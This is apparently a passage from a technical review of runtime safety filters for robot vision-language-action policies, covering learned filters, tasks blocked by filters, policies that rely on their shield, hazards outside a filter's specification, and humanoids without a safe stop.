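*Your Model Already Knows* (2026) guides the filter with the model's own attention, which is roughly a measure of which parts of the image most influence its output. This avoids adding another detector, but the filter may miss the same hazards that the policy misses.

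### Filters that are themselves learned

*Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network as the filter. It scores each group of five proposed actions before the robot carries them out. If the score is too low, the vision-language-action model must propose another group, up to a maximum of five. Another network, which estimates how well a sequence of actions will turn out, supplied most of the information for the training labels.

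On a test set of about 100,000 groups of actions, the filter rejected 98% of the bad groups and 4.9% of the good ones. In simulation, it raised a weak model's average success rate from 30.8% to 37.6%. Choosing at random among several proposals gave no consistent improvement, so the gain came from the filter's ability to separate good proposals from bad ones.

The filter helps the robot get tasks done, but it isn't a safety function. It lets through one bad group in 50, and nothing limits how often it makes the same mistake in the same situation. It is off for the first 20 steps of every task. If it rejects all five proposals, the robot carries out the one with the best predicted outcome instead of stopping. Each decision takes 1.1 seconds on average, during which a person can walk 1.8 m.

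*ShieldVLA* (2026) is a way of training the policy, although its name suggests a similar filter. A learned critic estimates whether the robot can still stay out of danger. Training rewards progress on the task when it can, and recovery when it can't. This may well produce a safer policy, but it doesn't provide a separate program that an assessor could check.

A learned filter can still be useful alongside a proved one. Sun and colleagues count dropped objects as failures, which a distance rule doesn't do. The learned filter could reject clumsy actions early, and the proved filter below it could enforce the distance or energy limit if the learned one made a mistake.

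### Tasks that the filter blocks

A filter that can always stop the robot can also prevent it from finishing its task. In Thumm and Althoff's first test, about 25% of the shielded agent's attempts ran out of time, mostly because the person was blocking the way to the target. Waiting is the right response if the person soon leaves. If the person stays, a policy that always responds to the same image with the same action may keep proposing the blocked movement.

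Swerving creates a different problem, because it can take the robot into situations that were not in the policy's training data. Hu and colleagues saw this in their longest tasks, where the success rate fell from 54.3% to 46.3% with the filter. To avoid an obstacle, the filter sometimes lifted the gripper to heights that were rare in the training data, and the policy then behaved erratically.

According to *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026), braking along the planned path keeps the robot in familiar situations but can't take it round an obstacle. The paper proposes training the policy on demonstrations that complete the same task along different paths, so that it can continue after the filter has pushed it aside. This training wouldn't affect the proof, which covers any policy.

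### A policy that leans on its filter

An agent that trains behind a shield may never learn to avoid dangerous movements itself. In Thumm and Althoff's experiments, the agent lost one point for every step it needed to reach its target, with no extra penalty for proposing a dangerous movement. The shield replaced such proposals, so they lowered the agent's score only if they slowed it down. If the fastest strategy is to rush towards a person and rely on the shield to brake, training will favour it.

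Nobody knows how strong this effect is in their agent, because they never ran it without its shield, and the unshielded agent they tested was trained separately. A simple experiment would be to train an agent with the shield, then switch the shield off in simulation and count the collisions.

Until someone has done this for a given policy, an assessor shouldn't treat the policy and the filter as two independent protections. The filter has to meet the required failure rate by itself, as if every action the policy proposed were dangerous. Engineers could also record how often the filter intervenes. A sudden increase after an update would reveal that the policy was proposing dangerous actions more often, even if nobody had been hurt.

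### Hazards outside the specification

A filter checks only what its specification describes. SARA shield limits the arm's energy, so it wouldn't stop a policy from dropping a heavy part on somebody's foot.

The filter can even cause such an accident. Suppose an arm with the 2022 shield's limits swings a part around a vertical axis 1 m away, at 2 radians per second. In ordinary movement, the gripper must hold about 1.1 times the part's weight. During an emergency stop, the much harder braking raises this to about 1.5 times. A gripper with too small a margin would drop or throw the part while somebody is nearby.

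Engineers can add more rules, as long as they can write them in terms of something the robot measures. *Runtime Safety Filtering for Two-Terminal Hazards in Robotic Battery Recycling* (2026) puts a filter around an unchanged vision-language-action model to handle a hazard unrelated to the distance to a person. A metal object can safely touch either terminal of a battery, but touching both causes a short circuit. The filter uses the geometry of the workcell to check for contact with both terminals.

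To prevent dropped loads, an engineer might require a minimum grip force whenever the gripper is above a certain height. That rule requires a force sensor and knowledge of the part's weight, and it doesn't help if the part is slippery. Each new rule also leaves fewer permitted actions, and two rules can conflict. If a person approaches while the arm is carrying a heavy part, the distance rule may require harder braking than the grip can withstand. The engineer then has to make the arm carry such parts slowly enough to satisfy both rules.

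### Robots that have no safe stop

The induction proof works with any set of safe states, stationary or not, as long as the robot never has to leave the set and can always reach it by a verified manoeuvre. A balancing robot doesn't reach a safe state just by standing still or cutting its power, but a humanoid might reach one by sitting down. The shield would have to check everywhere a person could go until the robot was seated. In the 3.3 seconds assumed earlier for stopping and sitting, a walking person could cover 5.3 m. In a busy warehouse, somebody would nearly always be within that distance, so the shield would rarely allow the robot to stand up and work.

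The manoeuvre itself is also harder to verify. SARA shield assumes that the arm follows its braking path with a known maximum error. If a neural network keeps the humanoid upright, that error depends on the network, so the proof would again rest on a learned controller.

Researchers have begun to put filters on humanoids, mainly to keep them from hitting things. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) lists several. One uses obstacle positions from a headset to filter a remote operator's commands. Another, ConstrainedMimic, restricts learned movements on a real robot, but it needs to have the shapes of the surroundings in advance. Keeping a hand away from an obstacle does not ensure that the robot can always come to rest safely. The SARA shield paper leaves the extension to humanoids for future work.
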